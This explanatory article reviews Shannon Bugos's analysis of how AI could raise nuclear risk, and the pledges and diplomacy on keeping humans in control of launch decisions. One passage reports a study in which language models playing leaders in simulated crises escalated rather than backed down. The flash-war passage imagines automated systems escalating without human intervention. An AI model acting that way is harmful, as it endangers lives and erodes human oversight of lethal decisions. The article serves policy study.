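# Shannon Bugos on AI, autonomy and nuclear command and control

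## Shannon Bugos's career and writing on military AI

Shannon Bugos is an arms control analyst who worked at the Arms Control Association, a small research and advocacy group in Washington, until January 2024, when she joined the U.S. State Department. Most of her published work concerns nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia and the development of hypersonic weapons, missiles that fly at five or more times the speed of sound. Her main work on artificial intelligence (AI) is *Arms Control Tomorrow* (2023), a report on how six military technologies could push a conflict toward nuclear war and what governments could do about it. The six include AI and lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

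The report came out in May 2023, but the project behind it ran from March 2021 to December 2022, so much of the underlying discussion predates the surge of public interest in chatbots. Bugos mainly has in mind software that sifts surveillance data, warns of attacks and suggests courses of action to commanders. Large general-purpose models appear as one topic that American, Russian and Chinese scientists might usefully discuss.

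### Career

Bugos earned a bachelor's degree in peace studies, English and business economics at the University of Notre Dame. As a student research assistant there, she read and coded published assessments of national armed forces for a project on genocide, which aimed to find out whether the structure of a country's government, military and police affects the likelihood of mass atrocity. She recounted on the *Shannon Bugos* page of Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute that she went to Ireland and Northern Ireland in the summer of 2015 to study a theater company whose founders wanted to create a space where Protestants and Catholics could imagine living in peace.

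She then managed communications and writing for the Truman Center for National Policy and the Truman National Security Project, where she helped members and senior staff with press work. She next joined the Arms Control Association as a research assistant, the position listed in an early author biography, Just Security's *Shannon Bugos*. Her opinion pieces from that period, collected on Defense One's archive page *Shannon Bugos*, are all about missiles and treaties. In one she urged President Biden to extend New START, the 2010 treaty limiting U.S. and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, for the full five years. In another, she and her colleague Kingston Reif argued against building new intermediate-range missiles. By 2022 she was a senior policy analyst.

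The association does advocacy as well as research. The Arms Control Association (2023) told its supporters that it supplies information about the world's most dangerous weapons, proposes ways to reinforce the barriers against nuclear and chemical arms, and tries to build support for disarmament diplomacy. That purpose bears somewhat on how to read Bugos. She acknowledges that new technologies could improve early warning and the verification of agreements, but she deliberately concentrates on the dangers.

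The association also publishes *Arms Control Today*, a monthly journal on nonproliferation and global security. According to the disclaimer in Arms Control Today (2025), opinions in the magazine belong to the authors alone, not to the association or its staff, so an article by one analyst there is poor evidence of what another thinks. Bugos also took individual responsibility for the content of her 2023 report.

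Bugos left the Arms Control Association on January 10, 2024, for the State Department's Office of Strategic Stability and Deterrence Affairs, as the association announced in its newsletter that month. The office develops and negotiates nuclear arms control agreements and analyzes compliance with them. Older web pages, including the association's undated staff profile, *Shannon Bugos, Senior Policy Analyst*, can leave the impression that she still works there. Xiaodon Liang is listed in her old post in the program for the association's *2024 Annual Meeting* (2024) and was still senior policy analyst in July 2026.

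The State Department has since merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. DiNanno (2026), the official overseeing them, told the Senate that the merger was long overdue. It is unclear whether Bugos still works at the department. Her known writing on AI ends in 2023, before several of the most important government statements on the subject.

### Writing on AI and autonomy

*Arms Control Tomorrow* is a report of about twenty pages, excluding notes. Besides AI and autonomous weapons, Bugos covers hypersonic weapons, cyberoperations against nuclear systems, anti-satellite weapons and drones. She chose technologies that armed forces already had or would have within about ten years, and that governments and civil society had begun to discuss. The categories overlap a good deal, since a drone can be autonomous and an autonomous weapon can depend on AI.

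Bugos arranged the report by type of danger, so AI has no chapter of its own. The four dangers are faster conflict, greater uncertainty, a smaller human role and arms racing. Her views on AI are scattered across the discussions of these dangers and the list of remedies that follows.

The work was part of a larger project of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, with funding from the German Federal Foreign Office. Bugos drew on five workshops with technical and policy experts. Three outside specialists, Marina Favaro, Herbert Lin and Heather Williams, advised her on the project and commented on the final text. The work summarizes expert judgment and published research. It includes no original experiments or war games, so its claims about how AI would behave in a crisis depend on the strength of the cases and arguments Bugos cites.

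This report is easy to confuse with *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023), which the association had published three months earlier. Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow there and for many years a professor of peace studies, wrote the earlier report by revising six of his articles from *Arms Control Today*. The articles had appeared between December 2018 and December 2020 in a series called "Arms Control Tomorrow", which later became the title of Bugos's report. One chapter deals at length with the automation of nuclear command, and another with autonomous weapons and the laws of war.

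Those arguments are Klare's. According to Klare, Bugos advised on recent developments, improved the final text, and supplied the glossary and the tables of U.S., Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons. But the association also named her and Klare joint leaders of its work on emerging military technologies.

Bugos took part in two public discussions in 2023 that touched on AI. On November 13 she and Jane Kinninmont of the European Leadership Network moderated an event on AI in nuclear decision-making, where the network presented its own research, sponsored by the State Department. The event announcement, the Arms Control Association's *The Risks That AI Poses for Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023), described all the nuclear-weapon states as accepting that a human should stay "in the loop" on any decision to use a nuclear weapon, and included the question of whether they mean the same thing by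 it.

The other discussion was a panel that the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Times* (2023) reproduced in July. The moderator asked directly about AI, but Sébastien Philippe, a Princeton researcher, answered rather than Bugos. Bugos described going through a virtual-reality simulation that puts the participant in the president's place during a decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. She said she had "never been so discombobulated and overwhelmed" in her life. She recalled that much of the information reaching her came from the Pentagon and that the more cautious voices got pushed aside. Her account did not involve AI, but it described how little room for judgment the people AI would advise may have, even when the decision is formally theirs.

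Bugos's regular reporting adds little on military AI. She contributed to the *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, an Arms Control Association newsletter. In the November 2023 issue, she and Mohammadreza Giveh signed the lead item, on Russia's withdrawal of its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty. The issue's one brief reference to AI is in an unsigned piece on a Pentagon strategy against weapons of mass destruction. When she left, the association praised her work on U.S.-Russian arms control, the cost of modernizing American nuclear forces, hypersonic weapons and "new and disruptive military technologies", but did not mention AI separately.

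Bugos has no known articles on several events relevant to her subject. One is the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), a bill Senator Edward Markey introduced that April to deny federal money for launching a nuclear weapon using an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Others are the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in February 2023, and the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which she is known to discuss only in passages of her report. Kuramitsu (2023) wrote the magazine's article on the U.S.-Chinese talks of November 2023, *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. Presidents Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, ten months after Bugos had left.

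### Basic terms

Bugos spends much of her opening chapter on definitions because, she notes, even "warhead" and "strategic stability" could mean different things to the United States and Russia in their talks, which affected what they negotiated and how they carried it out. She recommends agreeing on terms as an early step toward any control of AI or autonomous weapons.

Bugos defines *strategic stability* as a condition in which nuclear-armed countries see no incentive either to strike first (crisis stability) or to build up their strategic nuclear forces (arms race stability). Klare uses the term more narrowly, for a condition in which nuclear-armed states refrain from using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. By Bugos's definition, a technology such as AI can damage stability even in peacetime if it leads a rival to build more weapons.

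The technology also need not be connected to nuclear weapons. Bugos gives the example of an unarmed surveillance drone that helps locate a country's second-strike forces, the missiles and submarines meant to survive a first attack and retaliate. Such forces are valuable because an enemy cannot find them. A government that loses confidence that they can stay hidden has reason to use them early in a crisis, or to build more beforehand.

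*Nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3, means the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. In her discussion of cyberoperations, Bugos treats it as one of four parts of the nuclear enterprise, alongside the warheads, the vehicles that carry them and the supporting infrastructure. AI could be used at many points in NC3 before the launch order, such as in sorting satellite images for signs of a missile launch.

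AI itself, Bugos writes, is not "any particular, verifiable technology". She treats it as an umbrella term for computing techniques that let machines solve complex problems once left to human thought. For three related terms she relies on a 2020 report by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute:

- *Automation* means that a system responds mechanically to what its sensors pick up and goes through a fixed procedure. It cannot cope with uncertainty in its surroundings. The example is a robotic arm in a factory.
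- *Autonomy* is a more complex form of automation, in which a machine carries out a task without human intervention by following explicit or implicit rules.
- *Machine learning* is a way of making software. Developers build a system that can learn and then train it, for instance on labeled examples or by rewarding good results, and in the process the system adjusts its own settings and partly reprograms itself.

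Missile warning shows how automation, autonomy and machine learning differ. An alarm that sounds whenever a heat reading passes a set level is automated. A system that chooses on its own which objects to track, and redirects its sensors to follow them, has a degree of autonomy. Either could use machine learning, such as a component trained on past recordings to recognize launches.

The definitions are not fully consistent. If automation by definition cannot handle uncertainty, and autonomy is a kind of automation, then autonomous machines cannot handle uncertainty either, which is plainly not the intended meaning. The two are better read as positions on a scale. Bugos also describes autonomy as a by-product of AI, but a machine that follows hand-written rules can act without a person and without any learning. The distinction matters for policy because a regulation on machine learning would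 miss some autonomous systems, while one on autonomy would not cover a learning program that only gives advice.

*Human in the loop* means that a person must take part in a decision before a system can act on it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet for which Liang is the contact, traces the usual wording to a definition that the U.S. Defense Department adopted in 2012, under which a human operator must select and authorize specific targets. A human *on* the loop can stop the machine, but the machine doesn't have to wait for approval. A fully automated system has no human in the loop. These terms don't specify how much of the work leading up to a decision a machine may do, and a president who alone can order a launch may still be choosing from options that software has prepared.

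Bugos also distinguishes arms control from risk reduction, both of which are meant to make nuclear use less likely. She uses *arms control* for more official mutual commitments, which are often legally binding, and *risk reduction* for informal voluntary actions, joint statements and looser agreements. She expects risk reduction to be easier to achieve, partly because some of the new military technologies don't fit the categories a treaty would depend on.

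## How AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

Bugos took her list of risks from her project's five workshops, all held online. Each had 12 to 20 participants, including former officials and diplomats, and policy and technical experts. Four workshops each covered a single technology, one of them AI, and the fifth covered both drones and autonomous weapons. Participants first defined the technology and discussed how it might threaten strategic stability, then discussed remedies. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not disclose who said it.

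The project leaders kept the risks that participants raised repeatedly and with great concern, and grouped them into the report's four dangers. This is a reasonable way to learn what worries specialists, but not how likely those risks are. Bugos gives no probabilities, votes or count of dissenters, and readers can't tell whether a given worry came from a missile-warning engineer or a retired ambassador. The format also favored risks because every session set aside time to look for them.

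### Less time and more information

The main risk Bugos describes begins when AI-enabled sensor systems gather more data about a crisis than people can readily check and interpret, while fast weapons leave less time to do it. Leaders may then act out of panic or assume the worst about an incoming attack, especially if they think it threatens their second-strike forces. To cope, they may have AI analyze the information, then draw up possible responses, then recommend one. A person may still give the order, but would have little independent basis for rejecting the recommendation. In the most extreme case Bugos describes, the system also carries out the response.

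Much of the time pressure comes from missiles and would exist without AI. The workshop experts worried most about short- and medium-range hypersonic weapons in a war between Russia and NATO. A missile traveling at five times the speed of sound, roughly a mile a second, covers 500 miles in eight or nine minutes. To cover 2,000 miles in five minutes, the time Klare (2019) gave in *An 'Arms Race in Speed'*, a glide vehicle would have to fly at about 24,000 miles per hour, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

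Klare's 2023 report recounts the opposing argument from supporters of automation, who say AI can sift incoming data quickly enough to give leaders back some of the time that fast missiles take away. Whether leaders would gain that time depends on how governments use the minutes saved. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarizes a workshop with 30 participants, records a worry that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions and speed up a conflict. It also notes that the hoped-for gain in decision time has not been tested against other ways of achieving it. Herbert Lin, the Stanford researcher who advised Bugos, and the psychologist Paul Slovic have since given a similar warning. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that current systems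 could flood leaders with information and accelerate escalation.

### False alarms and exposed forces

Bugos has two main worries about AI, both involving software that sifts huge amounts of surveillance data. The software may report threats that aren't there, and it may find nuclear forces that their owners need to keep hidden. Most of her examples of uncertainty concern other technologies, such as a hypersonic missile that might carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

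A machine-learning system may fail, perform poorly or reinforce its users' biases if its training data doesn't represent the conditions it will face. Nuclear warning is an extreme case. Klare points out that the two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 are the only real nuclear attacks to learn from. Developers have to use war games and simulations, and nobody knows how closely those would match a real attack.

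Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when a warning system is very accurate. The numbers here are illustrative and not Bugos's. If an attack is under way in one check in a million, and the system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm in one check in 10,000, then a million checks will produce about one real alarm and 100 false ones. Only about 1 percent of alarms will be correct.

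Adding a second warning system with the same error rate makes alarms much more reliable if the two systems' errors are independent. Both would give a false alarm on the same check only once in 100 million checks, and a double alarm would be correct about 99 percent of the time. The benefit shrinks if engineers train both systems on the same simulations, or if one program merges the two data streams before a person sees either. If a crisis raises the chance that an attack is under way to one in a thousand for each check, even a single alarm is correct about 91 percent of the time. Leaders would then have good reason to believe an alarm at the time when a false one could do the most damage.

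Bugos expects AI-enabled surveillance to make second-strike forces, such as nuclear-armed submarines and road-mobile missiles, easier to find. Lin (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a country that could locate its adversary's submarines might be more likely to attempt a disarming strike. Fearing this, the adversary would have a reason to launch first.

A successful disarming strike would still be very hard. The attacker would have to find nearly all the submarines and launchers at about the same time, because even one surviving submarine could retaliate. AI can also help the side that is hiding. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop suggested that China might use it to predict and track American searches for its mobile missiles. But a government could lose confidence in its forces long before an enemy could reliably find them.

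### A smaller human role

Bugos uses a Soviet false alarm to show that people can act as "firebreaks". In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had about ten minutes to judge the alarm, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, but the system showed only a handful, and no radar had confirmed them. He correctly judged the alarm to be false.

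Bugos writes that Petrov chose not to report the attack to his superiors. Klare, her source for the episode, says he eventually told them he believed the warning was a computer error. Bugos also says that if Petrov had trusted the data, his superiors "would have likely pursued nuclear retaliation". This is doubtful, because at least three levels of command stood above his post and Soviet forces were organized to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, not in response to a satellite warning.

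Petrov's case better supports the more modest claim that a person can know things the warning data don't show. He spent most of his working time adjusting the warning system's software, according to Russia Matters, so he was unusually well placed to suspect a fault. A president advised by a machine-learning system that even its developers can't fully explain would have much less basis for suspecting one.

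Lin makes a related argument from an American false alarm in November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a working warning computer. A realistic tape supplies the same sensor data as a real attack, so an AI relying on those data alone would almost certainly have declared an attack. Someone had to check other information to recognize the false alarm. An AI with a direct link to the radars might have detected that their data didn't match the tape's, but only if its designers had foreseen the need for that link.

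Petrov avoided *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when it is wrong. Bugos also describes the opposite error, distrusting a system that is correct. It is hard to reduce both errors at once. An officer who has seen a hundred false alarms may dismiss the real one, and training people to doubt a machine could make this more likely.

Research since her report suggests that automation bias is common but not uniform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence from aviation and medical diagnosis, and finds that the effect's strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias and better calibrated in its views of AI. This finding is encouraging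 for trained officers but is weaker evidence about a president, who may have little such training and would face far more pressure than any experiment can create.

The most dramatic danger Bugos describes is a "flash war", in which machines misread incoming data and trigger possible nuclear responses within seconds. She attributes the idea to "one analyst", but the words are Paul Scharre's, and Klare had quoted them in 2019. The analogy is to a stock-market flash crash, in which competing trading programs react to one another. In a flash war, one country's system mistakes a routine movement for preparation to attack and orders precautions. The other country's system mistakes those precautions for preparation too and orders its own, and the cycle continues until one side launches.

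Some indirect evidence suggests that AI models can escalate against each other. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Threats led more often to counter-escalation than to compliance. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Because the models played leaders, the result is more relevant to AI that recommends courses of action than to warning software that processes radar signals, which has a much narrower job.

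Bugos lists AI and lethal autonomous weapons as separate technologies, but she conflates their risks here. She starts with overwhelmed leaders who rely on AI for analysis and advice, then quickly moves to autonomous weapons that escalate a conflict with little human oversight. These are different failures, because automation bias requires a person who makes the decision and trusts the machine too much, while a flash war requires machines on both sides that can act, or at least raise alert levels, before anyone intervenes. Advisory software could mislead a president even without autonomous weapons. Requiring a person to authorize every launch would interrupt a flash war before the first nuclear strike, but it would do little about a president who believes a false warning.

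### Arms racing

Bugos's evidence for an arms race is mostly about hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons. On AI, she relies on Lindsay Rand's argument that a country cannot verify how good a rival's AI is or how widely the rival uses it, so its planners have to go by perception and may build more than they need. An arms race is a less direct route to nuclear use than the other dangers, but it could leave both sides with more weapons, hastily tested software and deeper suspicions when a crisis comes.

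Lin agrees that verification is difficult. Satellites can show a country building missile silos and submarines, Lin explains, but an inspector can't tell what a computer is for without seeing the code it runs, which a determined government could disguise. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop said the resulting suspicion could lead a government to assume that its adversary had connected nuclear launch directly to its warning system, and to act on that assumption.

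Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In deterrence theory, a threat can be more effective when the leader who makes it seems unable to take it back. This would give a government a reason to automate on purpose and let its adversary know. The main chain of events that Bugos describes doesn't include this motive, because leaders in it give up control when events overwhelm them.

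### Benefits and later analyses

Bugos grants some benefits, including less danger to human operators and better early warning and verification, but doesn't try to weigh them against the risks. She says AI in particular might provide new verification tools. The benefits could be substantial. In the illustration above, cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would raise the chance that an alarm is correct from about 1 percent to about 9 percent, and would give leaders far fewer occasions for a fatal mistake. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks.

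Lin supports the central part of Bugos's argument, though as her former adviser he is not an independent check on it. He imagines a fully automated path from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation, with a president who is technically in the loop but knows only what the system supplies. Lin is more specific than Bugos about when this is dangerous. A false alarm can start a war by mistake if a country plans to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles explode. Bugos discusses that policy only among her remedies. Lin also judges AI less risky where mistakes have minor consequences, people have time to review the output and they can check it against a known truth. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets those conditions fairly well, but judging within minutes whether an attack has begun does not.

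Lin's claim that no one has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision is less convincing. Klare describes a 2019 article in which Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need an AI system with predetermined responses that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". John Shanahan, the Air Force general who then directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, publicly rejected the idea.

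In Bugos's chain, leaders knowingly hand work to machines. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, is more concerned about influence they may not notice. AI in intelligence analysis, conventional weapons and ordinary information networks will shape what reaches a president even if none of it is part of the nuclear command system. An error in image-recognition software could pass into an intelligence assessment and then into a recommendation to raise the alert level, without anyone involved knowing where it began. Shanahan also worries that officials might use chatbots to draft assessments that later feed into nuclear planning.

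Shanahan's informed opinion is that the risks of shorter decision times and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. He acknowledges that no current model or simulation can represent the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. So there is still no good estimate of the probability of the dangers Bugos describes.

It is also unclear how much these systems already use AI. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command and control. Three months earlier, the Federation of American Scientists had reported that parts of the American system already used it, mainly for early warning and signal processing. By September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as under way without the necessary safeguards. Part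 of the disagreement is probably about what counts as AI. The federation's main example is older, rule-based software that merges data from several command centers, while Shanahan is mainly concerned with newer, less predictable systems. Bugos's definition covers both, and by that definition the first link in her chain was probably in place before she wrote.

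## Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions

Bugos proposes a "tool kit" of measures to address these dangers, divided by how soon governments could adopt them. The near-term measures, which could be in place now or within five years, are crisis hotlines, shared definitions, norms of responsible behavior, unilateral declarations and confidence-building measures. The long-term measures would take ten years or more and involve more formal agreements between countries, though not always legally binding ones. She wants governments to pursue several measures at once.

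Workshop participants saw hotlines as a top priority for every technology. Washington and Moscow set up their first one months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and much later added a military line to avoid clashes over Syria. A hotline helps only if the other side answers, which Bugos considers more a political problem than a technical one. Participants had more doubts about norms. Skeptics repeatedly asked whether anyone would respect them in wartime, and others replied that a norm at least helps identify a country that behaves irresponsibly.

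All of Bugos's proposals for AI in nuclear command are in the near-term half of the tool kit. The long-term half mostly concerns missiles, space and autonomous weapons, and some of it assumes a U.S.-Russian treaty to succeed New START. New START expired on February 5, 2026, and the two countries have not replaced it.

### How a declaration could spread

A unilateral declaration requires nothing of other countries, but the government making it usually hopes they will follow. Bugos gives the example of the United States, which promised in April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth against satellites. Such tests leave debris in orbit. Within months, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom had made the same promise. That December, more than 150 countries voted for a UN resolution urging all countries to join. She argues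 that with enough support, such a promise could become a joint measure or even a treaty.

The example is stronger evidence that allies will follow a US promise than that rivals will. Bugos names four countries that have carried out destructive anti-satellite tests: China, India, Russia and the United States. Of these, only the United States had promised to stop, and the seven countries that followed it had never carried out such a test. A destructive test is also hard to hide because other countries can track the debris, whereas nobody outside a government can see how much of a launch decision it has left to software.

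### Proposals for nuclear command and control

Several of Bugos's proposals for NC3 were first meant to protect against cyberattack. One is the *fail-safe review*, in which a country checks whether its safeguards would prevent an unauthorized, accidental or mistaken launch. The United States announced in 2022 that it would commission an independent review of its nuclear weapons, NC3 and attack-warning systems, and Bugos urges China and Russia to consider doing the same. The American review was also meant to cover false warnings of attack, so it is relevant to AI as well as to hacking.

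The Nuclear Threat Initiative has since pursued the idea with Chinese experts. NTI (2026) describes a second unofficial dialogue, after a workshop in 2024, and plans for a third in Beijing around October 2026. The participants agreed to develop a detailed work plan, but unofficial talks cannot commit the Chinese government to a review.

Bugos also suggests that the United States keep its old NC3 system running beside the new one until the new one has a strong record of matching it, or build a small separate system that supports only the basic functions of retaliation. She offers both ideas as defenses against cyberoperations, because a more complex system has more components for an intruder to attack. Running the old and new systems together could also reveal errors by AI in the new one, if the old one gets its data separately. But most of the comparison would take place on quiet days, so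 it would reveal little about how the new system would behave in a crisis.

Ending the option of *launch on warning*, as Bugos proposes, would give leaders more time to find out whether a reported attack is real and what is coming. Supporters of the option point out that missiles in silos sit at known locations, so a president who waits may lose them. Bugos also proposes cutting or eliminating the American silo-based missiles, which would weaken that reason for haste. She lists both steps among the near-term measures but calls them "more remote".

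Three other proposals deal with AI directly:

- All countries could adopt new methods of testing AI-enabled weapons systems before fielding them. Bugos argues that even rivals share an interest in this, because a false alarm in one country's early-warning system could be disastrous for the others.
- American, Russian and Chinese scientists could discuss AI safety and standards, how to interpret and control AI systems, and which AI functions their countries may add to NC3. These talks address misperception and the fear of falling behind.
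- The five countries that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear-armed (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could outline their general AI strategies to one another, for the same reason.

As part of such an exchange, Russia could explain when its "Dead Hand" system would order a launch. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand so that it could still retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Bugos thinks Russia could state clear conditions for a launch without disclosing anything confidential. This seems optimistic, since an attacker who knew the conditions could plan a strike that avoided triggering the system. A vaguer statement would be safer for Russia but would do less to reassure anyone.

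### The Political Declaration of 2023

In February 2023 the State Department released its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of nonbinding guidelines that it hoped other governments would endorse. Bugos notes that the declaration called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. She considers guidelines "not fully adequate on their own", but thinks they can build agreement and prepare the way for stronger measures.

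The following year, her colleagues Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang were harsher, arguing in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) that none of the main efforts to reduce the risks of military AI, including the declaration, dealt adequately with nuclear escalation and arms racing.

Accounts differ on whether the declaration still covers nuclear weapons. Klare and Liang wrote in November 2024 that it recommended a human in the loop for all nuclear decision-making, and the Arms Control Association's newsletter repeated this. The association's executive director, Kimball (2026), says in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the sentence recommending this appeared in the original draft of February 2023 but is missing from the published version. Kimball's account is more convincing because it quotes the sentence and compares the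 two texts. The 2024 descriptions probably relied on the February draft. Bugos's description was correct when she wrote it, six months before the State Department issued the revised text in November 2023. Endorsing the current version does not commit a government to anything on nuclear weapons.

### Pledges, a bill and a law

Bugos's tool kit does not include a separate pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Governments have made many such pledges anyway, but the wording varies, as the examples in the Arms Control Association's fact sheet show:

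| Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|
| British defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times |
| American, British and French paper for the NPT review conference, August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| U.S. Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
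| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Section 1638 of the U.S. defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| Russian report for the NPT review conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in the nuclear field |

The word "informing" extends the 2022 American, British and French wording to work done before the decision, such as judging whether an attack is real. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision, and the human-action clause in section 1638 covers only what happens after the president has made it. The Trump administration kept the broader American wording in May 2026, promising to retain a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions.

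India and Pakistan have also expressed support for human control, so all nine nuclear-armed countries except Israel and North Korea are now on record. The pledge therefore has the support of rivals that had not made the anti-satellite promise when Bugos wrote. It is also easier to make, because it doesn't require them to give up an existing weapon or admit an inspector. Russia opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define it. Bugos's advice to settle definitions early looks sound here, but Russia's objection also shows how a government can use a missing definition as a reason not to commit itself.

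Of the two American legislative efforts, one was a funding ban and the other is a statement of policy. The 2023 bill against autonomous launches, which Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu promoted, would have made it illegal for officials to spend federal money on such a launch, whatever the president's policy. Congress did not pass it. Under Section 1638, which Congress did pass, the use of AI "should not" compromise the principle of human action, but the section doesn't forbid any spending or set a penalty. A later Congress could repeal either kind of measure, but an administration can't drop a funding ban by changing its own policy. Even the ban would have let the government fund AI that detects attacks or advises the president.

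### Talks between the United States and China

Bugos's most direct connection to the U.S.-Chinese arms control talks of November 6, 2023, is an unsigned item about them in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Mallory Stewart of the State Department met Sun Xiaobo of the Chinese Foreign Ministry for a day. A State Department official said afterward that the Americans had learned nothing new and that the Chinese had given little detail about their nuclear forces. When Biden and Xi met on November 15, they agreed to continue consultations on subjects including arms control.

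News Times (2026) reports that Biden and Xi announced an agreement that month to discuss the risks of AI, which led to a meeting in Geneva about six months later. The Americans wanted to talk about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese wanted to talk about American export controls. Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but no others followed. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* that in July 2024 China also ended its talks with the United States on reducing nuclear risks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

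China's public position on a pledge then changed quickly. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that at a Seoul summit in September 2024, China declined to sign a nonbinding declaration calling for human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as the first such agreement between the two countries. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says it took "a year of grinding diplomacy". This only weakly supports Bugos's idea that declarations spread by example, since China refused the multilateral text and accepted a narrower one only after direct negotiation. The Arms Control Association's newsletter noted that the two sides had not discussed how to carry out the commitment or guard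 against violations.

Under President Trump, progress came late in 2026. In May Trump told reporters that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi in Beijing. China did not mention nuclear arms control in its account and instead announced a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase the White House then adopted. As Davenport points out, China uses this phrase for politics and economics as much as for the military balance, so it means something quite different from Bugos's "strategic stability".

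At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The agreement is close to Bugos's proposal for hotlines, although a channel for AI incidents need not involve nuclear forces.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, contains no separate commitment on nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the one from Lima, since a nuclear launch would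 count as a major military action, but it is also vaguer. Bessent referred to "SI", or "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. Read literally, that term would exclude ordinary warning software.

Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by late November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

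### What the pledges leave out

The main objection to these pledges is that they allow the situation Herbert Lin describes, in which a president is in the loop but knows only what the system supplies. Klare and Liang point out that humans "in the loop" used to check and analyze the information from the NC3 system and deal with technical faults, as well as make the decision. AI could take over that other work even if a human still makes the decision.

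According to Kimball, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams".

Some paths to nuclear war would reach a decision covered by the pledges only very late. In one of Klare and Liang's examples, two nuclear-armed countries are in the early stages of a conventional war. One uses AI to plan limited strikes, but the software gives too little weight to the risk of escalation and selects a site that also serves the enemy's nuclear command. The enemy may read the strike as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, even though AI has had no role in any nuclear launch decision.

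The pledges still have some value because they give governments a public standard to cite against a rival, or their own military, that proposes automatic launch. But AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand launch decisions to machines, and that the greater danger is AI making people more likely to start a nuclear war. If so, the pledges rule out something governments were unlikely to do even without them.

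Bugos's proposals go further than the pledges. Ending launch on warning would help most, because it reduces the harm from a false alarm whether a person or a machine caused it. But it would not correct a mistaken analysis of an enemy's intentions, and she considers it among the measures least likely to be adopted soon. Scientific talks on AI in NC3 would address the right systems but would not limit what those systems do.

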